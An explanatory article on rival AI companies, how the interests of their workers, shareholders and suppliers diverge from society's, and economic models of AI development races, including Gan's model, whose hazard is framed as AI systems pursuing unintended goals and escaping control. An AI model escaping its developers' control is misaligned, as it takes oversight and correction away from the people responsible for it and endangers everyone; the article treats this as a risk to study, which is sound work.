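# Competition between AI companies and the conflicting interests of their workers, shareholders, suppliers and the public

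## Two rival AI companies and the groups that depend on them

A handful of companies develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and they compete for customers, staff, computing power and capital. A company's workers draw their pay from it and often own some of its shares, outside investors own much of the rest, and suppliers sell it chips or rent it data centres. These people form the company's stakeholder group, meaning everyone whose income or wealth depends on that company. Economists have long asked whether what benefits such a group also benefits society. The question now also arises in AI alignment, the research field concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals that people want them to pursue.

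In *Aligned with Whom?*, Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit (2022) imagine two large corporations that develop AI systems and compete fiercely, so that each improvement by one wins market share from the other. Each corporation's workers, shareholders and suppliers form a subgroup of society with an interest in that corporation's success. The two subgroups want opposite things, at least on market share, and what either wants may differ from what is good for the rest of society.

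### The rivals in December 2026

The example names no company, but the market now looks much like it. Three American companies lead: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google, which makes Gemini. Commentators often describe a race between two of them, but disagree about which two. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) picks Anthropic and Google, arguing that OpenAI loses far more money and cannot yet raise capital on the stock market. *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) also describes a two-horse race, but between Anthropic and OpenAI, whose best public models tie at about 174 on the capabilities index of the research institute Epoch AI. Other measures rank the companies differently. *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2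 had overtaken a Google model to lead the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark.

Anthropic's payments are the easiest to trace, because the company had to publish a prospectus before it listed its shares in November. Its workers receive salaries and shares, and some had already sold shares privately, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* (2026). Shareholders gain when the price rises, as it did from about $82 in late November to more than $110 on 1 December, by Pejic's account. Suppliers earn through long contracts. *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports minimum payments of $114.5 billion to Google through 2033 and $110 billion to Amazon through 2036, which Anthropic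 owes whether or not it uses the computing power. Broadcom, a chip supplier, also earns interest on notes that help to pay for Anthropic's chips, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). But the groups are less separate than in the example. Amazon and Google also own shares in Anthropic, resell Claude for a fee and build competing models. Even SpaceXAI, which develops the rival Grok models, has agreed to supply Anthropic with computing power for up to $120.5 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

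### Direct and social alignment

Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct from social alignment by whose goals count. Under direct alignment, an AI system pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of the effect on other people. They define the operator as whoever creates, runs and controls the system, which in the example is the corporation. Under social alignment, the system pursues goals consistent with those of society at large, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

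One of their cases shows that the same software, with the same effects, can be a failure of either direct or social alignment. Mark builds a recommendation model to keep users engaged on a social network, and the model increases political polarisation. If Mark had not thought of this and is dismayed by it, direct alignment has failed because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he finds out and changes nothing, the system is doing what he wants, and social alignment has failed.

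Much of the writing on alignment blurs this difference. Korinek and Balwit point to definitions based on what "we" want that don't say who "we" are. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) still finds that the term covers several ideals, with trade-offs between them. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) comes close to Korinek and Balwit's distinction by arguing that even successfully aligned systems do not necessarily keep society safe.

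Externalities separate the two kinds of alignment. An externality is an effect on people who did not agree to it and whom the beneficiary does not compensate, such as surveillance by an AI system. Korinek and Balwit also count effects that work through prices, as when automation lowers the demand for labour and wages fall. Externalities can be positive too, since a tool for scientific discovery may benefit the world far more than it benefits its developer. Social alignment requires a balance of benefits and harms that society would choose, which can include some harmful externalities. Korinek and Balwit note that a system that displaces some jobs may be well worth having.

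Korinek and Balwit consider an AI system that pursues the collective interest of one corporation's workers, shareholders and suppliers to be socially aligned at the level of that group. Although the two corporations clearly impose negative externalities on each other, they judge that the system also "is aligned at the society-wide level", because national and international social norms permit such competition so long as it benefits consumers and complies with the law.

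Korinek and Balwit base this verdict on an idea from social choice theory, the partial ordering, which ranks only the choices on which society broadly agrees. People may agree that A is better than B and better than C but disagree about B and C, in which case the ordering leaves B and C unranked. Korinek and Balwit call a system socially aligned if its choices fit the agreed rankings, and misaligned if it contradicts one. For corporations, the agreed rankings include duties, such as obeying the law and avoiding bias, and a wide freedom to design products and compete. Society has in effect agreed in advance that a company may hurt its rivals by making something better.

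### Business stealing

The two companies harm each other largely through business stealing, where one company gains only what the other loses. Suppose an improvement to company A's product moves $10 million of profit from company B's group to A's and is worth an extra $4 million to customers. Economists score such outcomes with a social welfare function, a formula that rates each possible outcome's value to society with a number. The simplest one adds up everybody's consumption with equal weight, so the transfer cancels out and society gains $4 million.

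The cancellation leaves out what Company A spends to bring the shift about. A would be willing to spend almost $10 million, and if it spends more than $4 million, society ends up poorer although A's group is richer. In that case B's group bears the loss, while customers still gain. A welfare function based only on the worst-off member of society could give a different result, depending on who B's workers are and what other jobs they can find. The shift is a transfer between rivals, perhaps a wasteful one, and not a conflict between A's group and the public at large.

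Competition between Anthropic and OpenAI may be lowering prices for their customers. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November at $8 per million tokens (fragments of text) that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version. Eight days later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices, according to *November 2026 AI Models* (TecAdmin, 2026). The matching prices are weak evidence of competition, since cheaper computing also lowers prices. OpenAI's discounts are stronger evidence. *Битва ИИ-гигантов* ("Battle of the AI giants"; Minval Politika, 2026), citing *The Economist*, reports that OpenAI's revenue from corporate customers doubled in the third quarter, helped by discounts meant to make its products more attractive than Anthropic's.

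The real market differs from the example in that much of what the two companies' groups gain must come from new spending or from other firms. Pejic puts third-quarter revenue at $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI, with both growing by roughly half each quarter. The gap between them is uncertain because they count revenue differently. Two companies cannot both grow that fast by taking customers from each other, though business stealing still matters a great deal for which of them leads.

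### Shared hazards and other harms

The calculation changes when competition leads a company to move faster and so raises a risk of disaster that everyone shares. Suppose a company brings forward a release, and its group gains *G* as a result. The haste raises the probability of a disaster by *d*, and the disaster would do *L* of harm to humanity. The group bears only a share *s* of that harm, so it comes out ahead in expectation whenever *G* is greater than *s* × *d* × *L*. Society comes out ahead only if the earlier release adds more than *d* × *L* in value, excluding gains that are matched by a rival's losses.

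An early release can benefit the group that depends on a company even when it is bad for the world as a whole. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing early gains a group of 800,000 people $1 billion but adds a one in ten thousand chance of a disaster costing $100 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, and in a world of eight billion people the group's share of it is $1 million. Its members can sincerely dislike the risk and still gain far more than they expect to lose. The world is worse off unless the earlier release is worth more than $10 billion to everyone together. Formal race models also include the rival's response, but even without it, the added risk differs from business stealing because it falls on customers, bystanders and the rival's group alike, and nobody receives what they lose.

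*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (Boston 25 News, 2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation upon the whole industry. *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* (NDTV Profit, 2026) adds the company's caution that others may not adopt similar safety measures, which would leave risks that its own approach cannot fully reduce. In *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (CBS News, 2026), David Hsu of the Wharton School describes investors as funding a race in which capability could outpace safety. The prospectus shows that Anthropic considers part of the danger outside its control, but it is weak evidence of how likely any of this is, since companies must disclose risks to investors and commonly list many.

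Pejic attributes the rise in Anthropic's share price around 1 December partly to news that its models might have broken some encryption standards and partly to the company's entry into a stock index, but does not separate the two effects. If the news proves correct, everyone who relies on those standards will have to replace them, and Anthropic's shareholders will not pay for the replacement. Yet a weakness that a company finds and discloses may do less damage than one that a criminal finds first, so the net effect on the public could even be positive. Despite their rivalry, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among eight companies that jointly urged a rapid move to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #197*.

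A shared hazard can put a company's group in conflict with society. So can other uncompensated harms, if society judges that they outweigh the benefits. Korinek and Balwit mention manipulated consumers, unfair discrimination in hiring and lending, and mass surveillance. The clearest case is a breach of something society already agrees on, such as a law. But on their account a company can obey every law and still do wrong, because existing norms do not yet cover some harms. They give the example of surveillance, which once took so much labour that governments reserved it for a few important targets, and rules against mass surveillance would have been redundant. AI reduced the labour needed, and new rules became necessary. A race that adds to a risk of catastrophe may likewise be lawful mainly because lawmakers never had to think about it.

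*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) goes further and questions the economic system itself, arguing that an economy whose goal is endless growth is unlikely to produce AI that serves human wellbeing. On that view, it matters little that current norms permit the competition. Korinek and Balwit partly allow for this criticism, because they expect norms to change, but their test still depends on what society agrees to, and a society can agree to something harmful.

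A company can also bind itself to look beyond its own group. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a US company form whose directors must balance profit with a stated public purpose. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the interests to be balanced include stockholders' financial interests, the interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Korinek and Balwit observe that a perfectly altruistic operator would solve the problem of social alignment. But they warn that an altruist who misjudges what society wants, or fails to notice when that changes, becomes a dictator.

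### What society agrees on

All of this assumes that there is something society wants. Korinek and Balwit claim that agreement generally shrinks as a group grows, so a company can agree on more than a nation can, and a nation on more than humanity. This follows if agreement means unanimity, because a new member can remove a pair of options from the shared ranking by disagreeing about it but can't add one. For example, everyone tied to company A may rank "A leads the market" above "B leads the market", but the group no longer shares that ranking once it includes the people tied to B.

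Majority voting does not fill the gaps. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in 1785 that it can go round in circles. Suppose three equally large groups of voters must choose between a tax on AI companies, compulsory safety tests and no new rule:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Tax | Tests | No new rule |
| Group 2 | Tests | No new rule | Tax |
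| Group 3 | No new rule | Tax | Tests |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer the tax to the tests, groups 1 and 2 prefer the tests to no new rule, and groups 2 and 3 prefer no new rule to the tax. Each option loses to another by two to one, so majority voting produces no consistent ranking of the three, even though every voter has one.

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this problem extends beyond majority voting. He considered methods that meet two modest conditions: they follow any unanimous preference, and their ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. With three or more options, no such method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a complete and consistent social ranking, unless it adopts one person's ranking. So when a company's critics say that society would prefer it to slow down, there may be no social preference, only groups with different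 preferences.

Korinek and Balwit propose using the parts of society's preference ordering that do exist, and accepting near-universal agreement where unanimity is out of reach. Their model is human rights, a short list of entitlements that leaves most other choices open. For humanity as a whole they suggest a few candidates: basic AI safety to avoid human extinction, human involvement in the gravest decisions of autonomous weapons, and no superhuman system that displaces all labour unless people have the means to live. The first bears directly on a race between companies, but it ranks outcomes, while the companies are choosing among degrees of risk. Nearly everyone prefers survival to extinction, but that preference doesn't settle whether a company should accept a one-in-a-million chance of disaster to deliver a medicine a year sooner. The ordering may well have a gap on such questions.

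## Economic models of the race between companies

Economists modelled races between companies long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In the patent-race models that Glenn Loury published in 1979 and Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz in 1980, each company decides only how much to invest in research. Investing more tends to bring the invention sooner, and the first company to succeed takes the prize. Companies can spend too much on the race because part of the winner's gain is business taken from rivals. Wasted money is the only loss such a race can cause. Models of AI companies add the risk of a disaster that ruins them all, which grows as the companies develop their systems faster.

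### Cutting safety to win

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early, simple model of this kind, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates its structure. Several companies race to build a transformative AI system. Each has a capability between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the company with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster, so if the winner chose 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30 percent. A disaster leaves every company with nothing. Otherwise the winner receives 1 and each loser receives 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much worse it is to lose than to win.

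Suppose that no company knows anyone's capability, including its own. A small cut in safety improves a company's chance of winning but makes a disaster more likely if it wins. In equilibrium, where no company can do better by changing its choice alone, each of *n* companies chooses a safety level of μ / (*n* × *e*), or full safety if that figure is above 1. If μ is 1 and the losers get nothing (*e* = 1), two companies each choose a safety of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Four companies each choose 0.25, and the chance rises to 75 percent. If the losers get half of what the winner gets (*e* = 0.5), two companies choose full safety.

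A bigger difference between winning and losing makes overtaking more valuable, so companies give up more safety to do it. Additional rivals also lead companies to give up safety, but for a different reason. A small gain in speed improves a company's odds as much as before, but the company is now less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to matter.

In this model, safety is lower when companies know more about their capabilities. If every company can see everyone's capability, the leader sets its safety level to its lead divided by *e*, the level at which the runner-up would gain nothing by cutting corners to overtake it. For two companies with μ and *e* both at 1, the average lead is a third, so average safety falls from a half to a third. Each company moves once and cannot wait to see whether a rival will show restraint, so it can use what it knows only to decide how much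 safety to give up.

The assumption that safety work slows companies down is plausible. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. But the results of these models depend heavily on how much market share it loses.

### Gan's model: the price of one more month

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan (2026) has the companies choose how fast to go, whereas Armstrong and his co-authors have them choose how safe to be. Three companies, which Gan calls labs, pass through a takeoff period that starts when AI systems can automate machine learning engineering and ends when they surpass human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes its models more capable. It chooses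 a fixed share for capability research.

That share determines when the company reaches the end of the period. If the company uses half of its computing power for capability research and 5 percent for safety, it takes 18 months. If it halves the research share, it still takes only about 22 months. The delay is short because research has diminishing returns and the company's total computing power doubles every six months, so a slower company reaches the later stages with more computing power.

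The share also affects the hazard, which Gan interprets as the risk that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend and escape control. Part of the hazard builds up each month that a dangerous model is in use, and the rest comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research reduces both parts, and in Gan's baseline a year of it cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Going slower therefore means more months of exposure but also more knowledge at each stage. Gan defines the value of a month as the net amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard *H*. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so an *H* of 1.39 corresponds to 75 percent. If safety research produced no knowledge, the value of a month would be negative and nobody in the model would have a reason to slow down.

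At the end of the period, the three companies compete for a commercial prize, which Gan assumes is worth as much as the rest of their combined value. A one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a company one year ahead of both rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning instead of one third. A catastrophe that starts at any one company destroys what all three stood to gain.

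Now suppose that a company considers arriving one month later. It loses 0.25 percent of its expected payoff because money that comes later is worth less, and another 2.5 percent because its odds of winning the prize get worse. In return the industry's cumulative hazard falls, but only by a third of the value of a month, since its two rivals have not slowed down. The value of a month must therefore reach three times 2.75 percent, or 8.25 percent, before the delay pays. Gan calls this threshold the hurdle. In general it is

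*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of companies, *r* the monthly discount rate, κ the sensitivity of the contest to arrival dates, and π the prize's share of the industry's total value.

If a common rule delays all three companies by a month, the hazard falls by the full effect of a month's delay and no company's odds of winning change. The only loss is the 0.25 percent from waiting, so the benefit needed to justify the delay is 33 times lower than when they race.

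The table shows how this affects speed and risk. It includes two hypothetical races that leave out one of the forces behind the high hurdle. The 37-month figure follows from Gan's formula for the arrival date.

| Case | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power in capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 8.25 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
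| Companies race, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 11.8% |
| Companies race for the prize, but each counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75 | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

After 69 months of doubling every six months, each company has almost 2,900 times its original computing power, so even a research share of 0.06 percent gives it more for research than it had in total at the start. The model assumes that companies keep buying chips at this rate for nearly six years while hardly using them for capability research. A common rule that could delay arrival by at most a year would have much less effect. The period would last 30 months, and the probability of catastrophe would be 47 percent.

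### How much of the race is a contest

The race differs from the common rule for two reasons. The first is the contest, in which a company speeds up to take the prize from its rivals. The second is that a company's haste endangers the prospects of all three companies, but the company considers only the danger to its own. Gan calls this the hazard externality.

How much each force explains depends on which one Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 11.8 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the probability to 33 percent, and removing the contest after that lowers it to 5.8 percent, which closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest explains 65 percent of the gap.

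The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. The racing hurdle is three times the sum of 0.25 and 2.5, and the tripling comes from the hazard externality. A company that counts only a third of the hazard gives every private reason for speed three times as much weight as it otherwise would, and competing for the prize is by far the largest of these reasons. Gan therefore attributes the tripled amount to the contest if he removes the contest first, but only the untripled amount if he removes the externality first. Neither order is correct, and averaging them is a convention for dividing an effect that the two forces produce jointly.

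The contest accounts for less of the gap when the danger is lower. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule reduces it to 3.8 percent. The contest's share of the gap is then 69 percent when Gan removes the contest first and 20 percent when he removes it second. The average is 44 percent, so the hazard externality accounts for the larger share.

These shares also depend on how Gan set the strength of the contest. He assumed that racing companies put half of their computing power into capability research, then made the contest just strong enough for that choice to be worthwhile, without measuring the value of a head start. The contest therefore accounts for whatever the other motives leave unexplained. For the hurdle, the contest makes up about 94 percent of the difference between racing and the common rule, and Gan acknowledges that his starting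 assumptions largely determine that figure.

The method stops working when the full-speed danger is below about 11.8 percent, because the other two motives alone would then push companies past the assumed half, leaving nothing for the contest to explain. In the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites, the median estimates are 5 to 10 percent. He argues that his figure should be higher because it supposes a takeoff at full speed. That is reasonable, but anyone who thinks the danger is that low cannot use this model to show that the contest drives the race.

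### Restraint by one company, and open publication

Gan also considers the case where only one company slows down, adopting the common rule's research share of 0.06 percent. Its two rivals reduce their shares only from 50 to 35 percent, since they are still competing with each other, and their systems still contribute most of the hazard. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the same rule achieves when it binds everyone. If all three companies promised to follow the rule, each would still gain by breaking it, because the value of a month at that slow pace is far below the racing hurdle.

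A smaller act of restraint may bring no response. When the companies start level, rivals answer a slight slowdown by slowing down themselves only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the rest of one company's value. With two companies that multiple is zero, so the rival always slows a little. With three it is 3, the same as the prize in Gan's baseline, so the rivals do not react. With four it is 8, and if the prize were smaller than that, the rivals would speed up.

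Open publication is the other way to slow the race in Gan's model. If every company published its capability findings immediately, all three would work from one shared frontier and nobody could get ahead. This would remove both the contest and the hazard externality. A company's research would bring everyone's arrival forward by a third as much as before, which would reduce its own gain from speed in the same proportion as the hazard it takes into account. Companies would therefore choose the same slow pace as under a common rule.

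Gan points out that real publication falls short of this ideal, because companies would publish late and keep some research private, and what they published would also inform foreign rivals. His model leaves out people who might misuse published methods. It also assumes that companies keep buying chips, although a company that can never get ahead of its rivals has less reason to pay for them.

### Splitting an industry among more companies

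In Gan's model, more rivals make each company race harder. Two companies each put 11 percent of their computing power into capability research and face a 53 percent probability of catastrophe. Three put in 50 percent and face 75 percent, and four put in 95 percent and face 81 percent. Gan assumes that the number of companies doesn't change how dangerous the industry is at a given pace, so these increases come from incentives alone. If each additional company's system instead adds its own danger, each company may slow down as the number of companies grows, but the total risk still rises in every case he computes.

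In Gan's model, each additional company brings its own computing power. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead model companies that share a fixed total of resources. Each company divides its share between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Speed raises a company's chance of getting there first, while safety lowers the risk of disaster but delays AGI. A single company with all the resources would have no rival to overtake. When more companies share the same total, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

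This reverses the usual advice to favour more companies because rivalry tends to lower prices and spur innovation. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that mergers improve welfare in some circumstances. Their result concerns only the trade-off between speed and safety, and a monopoly over such a technology would create other problems.

They also identify a critical number of companies, below which each company can expect to gain from reaching AGI and above which companies expect a loss but race anyway. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe affects a company whether or not it takes part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

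Suppose, with invented numbers, that the winner earns $10 billion and a disaster costs each company $20 billion. If two companies race, the chance of disaster is 40 percent. The two are equally likely to win, so each has a 30 percent chance of winning without a disaster, which is worth $3 billion. Each also has an expected loss of $8 billion from disaster, so it expects to lose $5 billion overall. If one company withdraws and its rival races alone, the chance of disaster is 30 percent, and the company that withdrew expects to lose $6 billion. Each company therefore does better to stay in, although both would do better if neither raced.

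*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by treating the race as an investment that a company can make now or postpone. It describes a "suicide region" in which competitive pressure forces companies to invest and deploy as quickly as possible despite an expected loss. It argues that well-designed private liability could deter them because the leader cannot reliably discount the worst outcomes. Liability only deters a leader that expects to pay, however, and nobody could collect damages after the worst disasters. The paper responds that lesser disasters arise from the same failures, so a company that fears being sued for those would also avoid the worst.

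The critical number also determines whether limits on computing power help. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources for each company always hasten AGI, but whether they raise or lower the risk depends on whether the number of companies is above or below the critical number. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may make development safer when there are few companies, because companies can spend more on safety as well as on speed. A limit on chips could therefore make development less safe in an industry with few competitors. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

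### When rivals can hold back together

In Gan's model, each company chooses its speed only once, so it cannot reward a rival's restraint or punish its haste. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study what changes when companies watch each other and respond.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two companies that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A company's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The hazard depends on the more advanced company's technology and ends when both have stopped. When the risk is low compared with the profits from continuing, each company continues whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, each company wants to stop as long as the other stops too.

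Suppose two companies are equally advanced and one has stopped development. If another month of development would permanently raise the other's profits by 2 percent, it continues when the chance of ending those profits is 1 percent and stops when the chance is 3 percent. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when each company immediately sees the other stop, neither goes beyond the point where this risk outweighs the gain. A company can safely stop there because its rival will see it stop and then prefer to stop too. The companies still develop the technology at least as far as a monopolist would.

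This result requires both good information and trust between the companies. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither company ever stops and disaster is certain. The same can happen if each company suspects that its rival might be reckless and never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it is moderate, the companies may stop at once or race until disaster, depending on what they expect of each other. When it is high, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever. Detecting a stop faster can do harm when trust is moderate, because each company then loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

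A second model, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), lets the two companies change speed at any time, from a complete pause to a maximum speed of 1, so stopping is no longer final. Society's ability to make AI safe, the safety threshold, advances at a fixed speed *g*, below 1. There is no risk until the more advanced company passes the threshold. Beyond it, the hazard rises or stays the same as the distance grows. A company's own progress raises its profits at the rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β. Pacing in this model means keeping level with the threshold.

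Two cutoffs determine what can happen:

- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Both companies earn more by racing together than by pacing together, even after allowing for the risk to their own profits.
- If the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not, because slowing down for a while pays even against a rival that never slows.
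- Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and the companies prefer pacing. But neither can bring it about simply by slowing down, since the result depends on how the other responds.

If safety advances at half the companies' maximum speed, α is 2 and β is 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The distance between them is always (1 − *g*)β, so the more a company's progress hurts its rival, the wider the range in which two companies can end up in a race that neither wants. Business stealing creates a problem that a credible agreement could solve. Between the cutoffs, the threat of a permanent race can enforce such an agreement. Each company paces as long as the other does, and both race forever after any breach.

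When the risk of disaster is below the lower cutoff, an agreement between the companies won't help, because both gain from racing. But such a risk is low only relative to their profits, since Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs a company its future profits and nothing else. It may still be far too high for the public. They note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also took account of losses to society.

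Secrecy makes restraint harder. AI companies often have more capable models in-house than those they have released, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. A company that secretly races during the delay builds up a lead that its rival cannot undo. Between the two cutoffs, if the hazard never rises above the upper one, pacing survives only when the delay is short enough. When the effective hazard is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing survives a delay of any length. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as the research organisation METR, could in effect shorten the delay.

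Armstrong and his co-authors find that information makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh find that it usually makes restraint easier. The findings differ because only the later models let companies respond to what they learn. AI companies plainly can respond, since they consider each other when setting prices and release dates, so the later models are the better guide on this point. But information about capabilities can also alarm a company that has fallen behind, and a model in which the two companies start level and can move equally fast does not fully capture that.

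### What the models imply for the White House Accord

Gan applies his model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. He concludes that the accord will not slow the race because it puts no limit on speed. Each company still gains as much from speeding up as before and faces the same hurdle of about 8.3 percent a month.

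The audits might still reduce risk by leading companies to do more for safety. Gan tests this by raising every company's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power. Racing companies then put the rest into capability research, leaving none for customers, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. Under a common rule with the same safety share, it would be 4.1 percent. Similarly, if safety research were a quarter more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent at an unchanged speed, but racing companies would speed up, so it would fall only to 66 percent. Across the cases Gan reports, this speeding up cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain from better safety research.

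His conclusion holds for companies that cannot respond to one another. On Fudenberg and Koh's reasoning, auditors could help sustain a slower pace by showing each company how far its rivals' unreleased models had advanced. Gan notes that the accord does not require companies to publish audit results. It also contains no promise about speed. If the companies added such a promise, the auditors who now check safety controls could also reveal who was breaking it.

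### Assumptions behind the numbers

Gan calls his numbers illustrative, and he takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The results can change a lot with assumptions that nobody has measured. If a head start counted for half as much, racing companies would put 8 percent of their computing power into research instead of 50, and the probability of catastrophe would be 49 percent. If it counted for twice as much, they would put 95 percent into research, and the probability would be 81 percent.

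Much therefore depends on how decisive an early lead is. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, an online forum post, criticises simple models of safety races for drawing their results from unrealistic assumptions. In some of these models, the company that puts slightly more into capabilities wins everything. Gan's model avoids that assumption, since a company that arrives late can still win the prize. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have overtaken one another repeatedly, which suggests that a lead is often brief. But a lead might last much longer once AI systems do much of the research, which is the period Gan models.

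Gan also assumes a prize of fixed size, so one company can win more only at another's expense, whereas the real market is growing fast. If faster development enlarged the market, some of what he counts as business stealing would be new value. That would weaken the case that the contest is wasteful, but it would not reduce the hazard.

These models all treat a company as a single actor with a single aim, although its workers, shareholders and suppliers have different stakes in its success. A company can also have a stake in a rival's success. Google holds shares in Anthropic, so it loses less if Anthropic wins, which corresponds to a lower *e* and more safety in the model of Armstrong and his co-authors. Most of the models also assume that companies calculate correctly and expect their rivals to do so, which economists can test on human players in the laboratory.

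Gan's common rule maximises the joint payoff of the three companies, which is not the choice society would make. It leaves out the customers who would benefit from better AI sooner, which would favour going faster, and the outsiders whom a catastrophe would harm, which would favour going slower. If a catastrophe could kill most people, the harm to outsiders would probably matter much more, and 69 months might be too short. At lower stakes the benefit to customers could matter more, so the 51 months between the two paths measure only how far the companies depart from their own common interest. An agreement to serve that interest would also attract scrutiny from competition authorities, who normally forbid rivals to agree to compete less. Gan argues for distinguishing agreements on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but says his model does not show that exempting research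 agreements from competition law would be harmless.

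## Why workers, shareholders and suppliers favour their own company

When two AI companies race, an engineer with shares in one of them, a pension saver and a chip supplier can have good reason to want different speeds. Each person's preference depends on how much they gain if one company wins, how much they gain if its rival wins, and how much a disaster would harm them. A simple rule combines these quantities.

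### The stake rule

Suppose that companies A and B compete for a prize that only one of them can win. If A speeds up while B does not, A's chance of winning rises by Δp, B's chance falls by the same amount, and the chance of disaster rises by Δq. Take a person who becomes richer by *a* if A wins and by *b* if B wins, and who loses *L* in a disaster. A's speeding up adds Δp × *a* to what this person can expect and subtracts Δp × *b* and Δq × *L*. They are better off when

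Δp(*a* − *b*) > Δq × *L*.

The stake *a* is how much more a person would have if their company won than if it lost, not the total value of their shares. A worker whose shares would be worth $12 million if A won and $2 million if it lost has a stake of $10 million. *L* is the value in dollars of everything the person would lose in a disaster, including their life. Someone who would pay at most $50,000 to avoid a one in a thousand chance of disaster has an *L* of $50 million.

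In this invented example, speeding up raises A's chance of winning by 5 percentage points (Δp = 0.05) and the chance of disaster by 0.1 points (Δq = 0.001). A's worker has a $10 million stake in A, none in B, and an *L* of $50 million. If only A speeds up, this worker expects to gain $500,000 from the better odds and lose $50,000 from the added risk, a net gain of $450,000. B's worker, who has the same stake in B and the same *L*, expects to lose $500,000 from B's worse odds and $50,000 from the added risk, a total of $550,000. If both companies speed up, neither improves its odds but the risk rises twice, so each worker expects to lose $100,000.

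Whatever B does, A's worker does better if A speeds up. When B keeps its old speed, A's worker gains $450,000 if A speeds up and nothing if it doesn't. When B speeds up, A's worker loses $100,000 if A also speeds up and $550,000 if it doesn't. The same is true for B's worker. Yet if both companies speed up, each worker ends up $100,000 worse off than if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

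A worker at A would object to A speeding up only if *L* exceeded $500 million, which is 50 times the stake. A worker can have a lower *L* without being reckless. US government agencies value a prevented death at somewhat more than $10 million when they assess safety rules, so an *L* of $50 million is already high for someone who thinks only of their own death.

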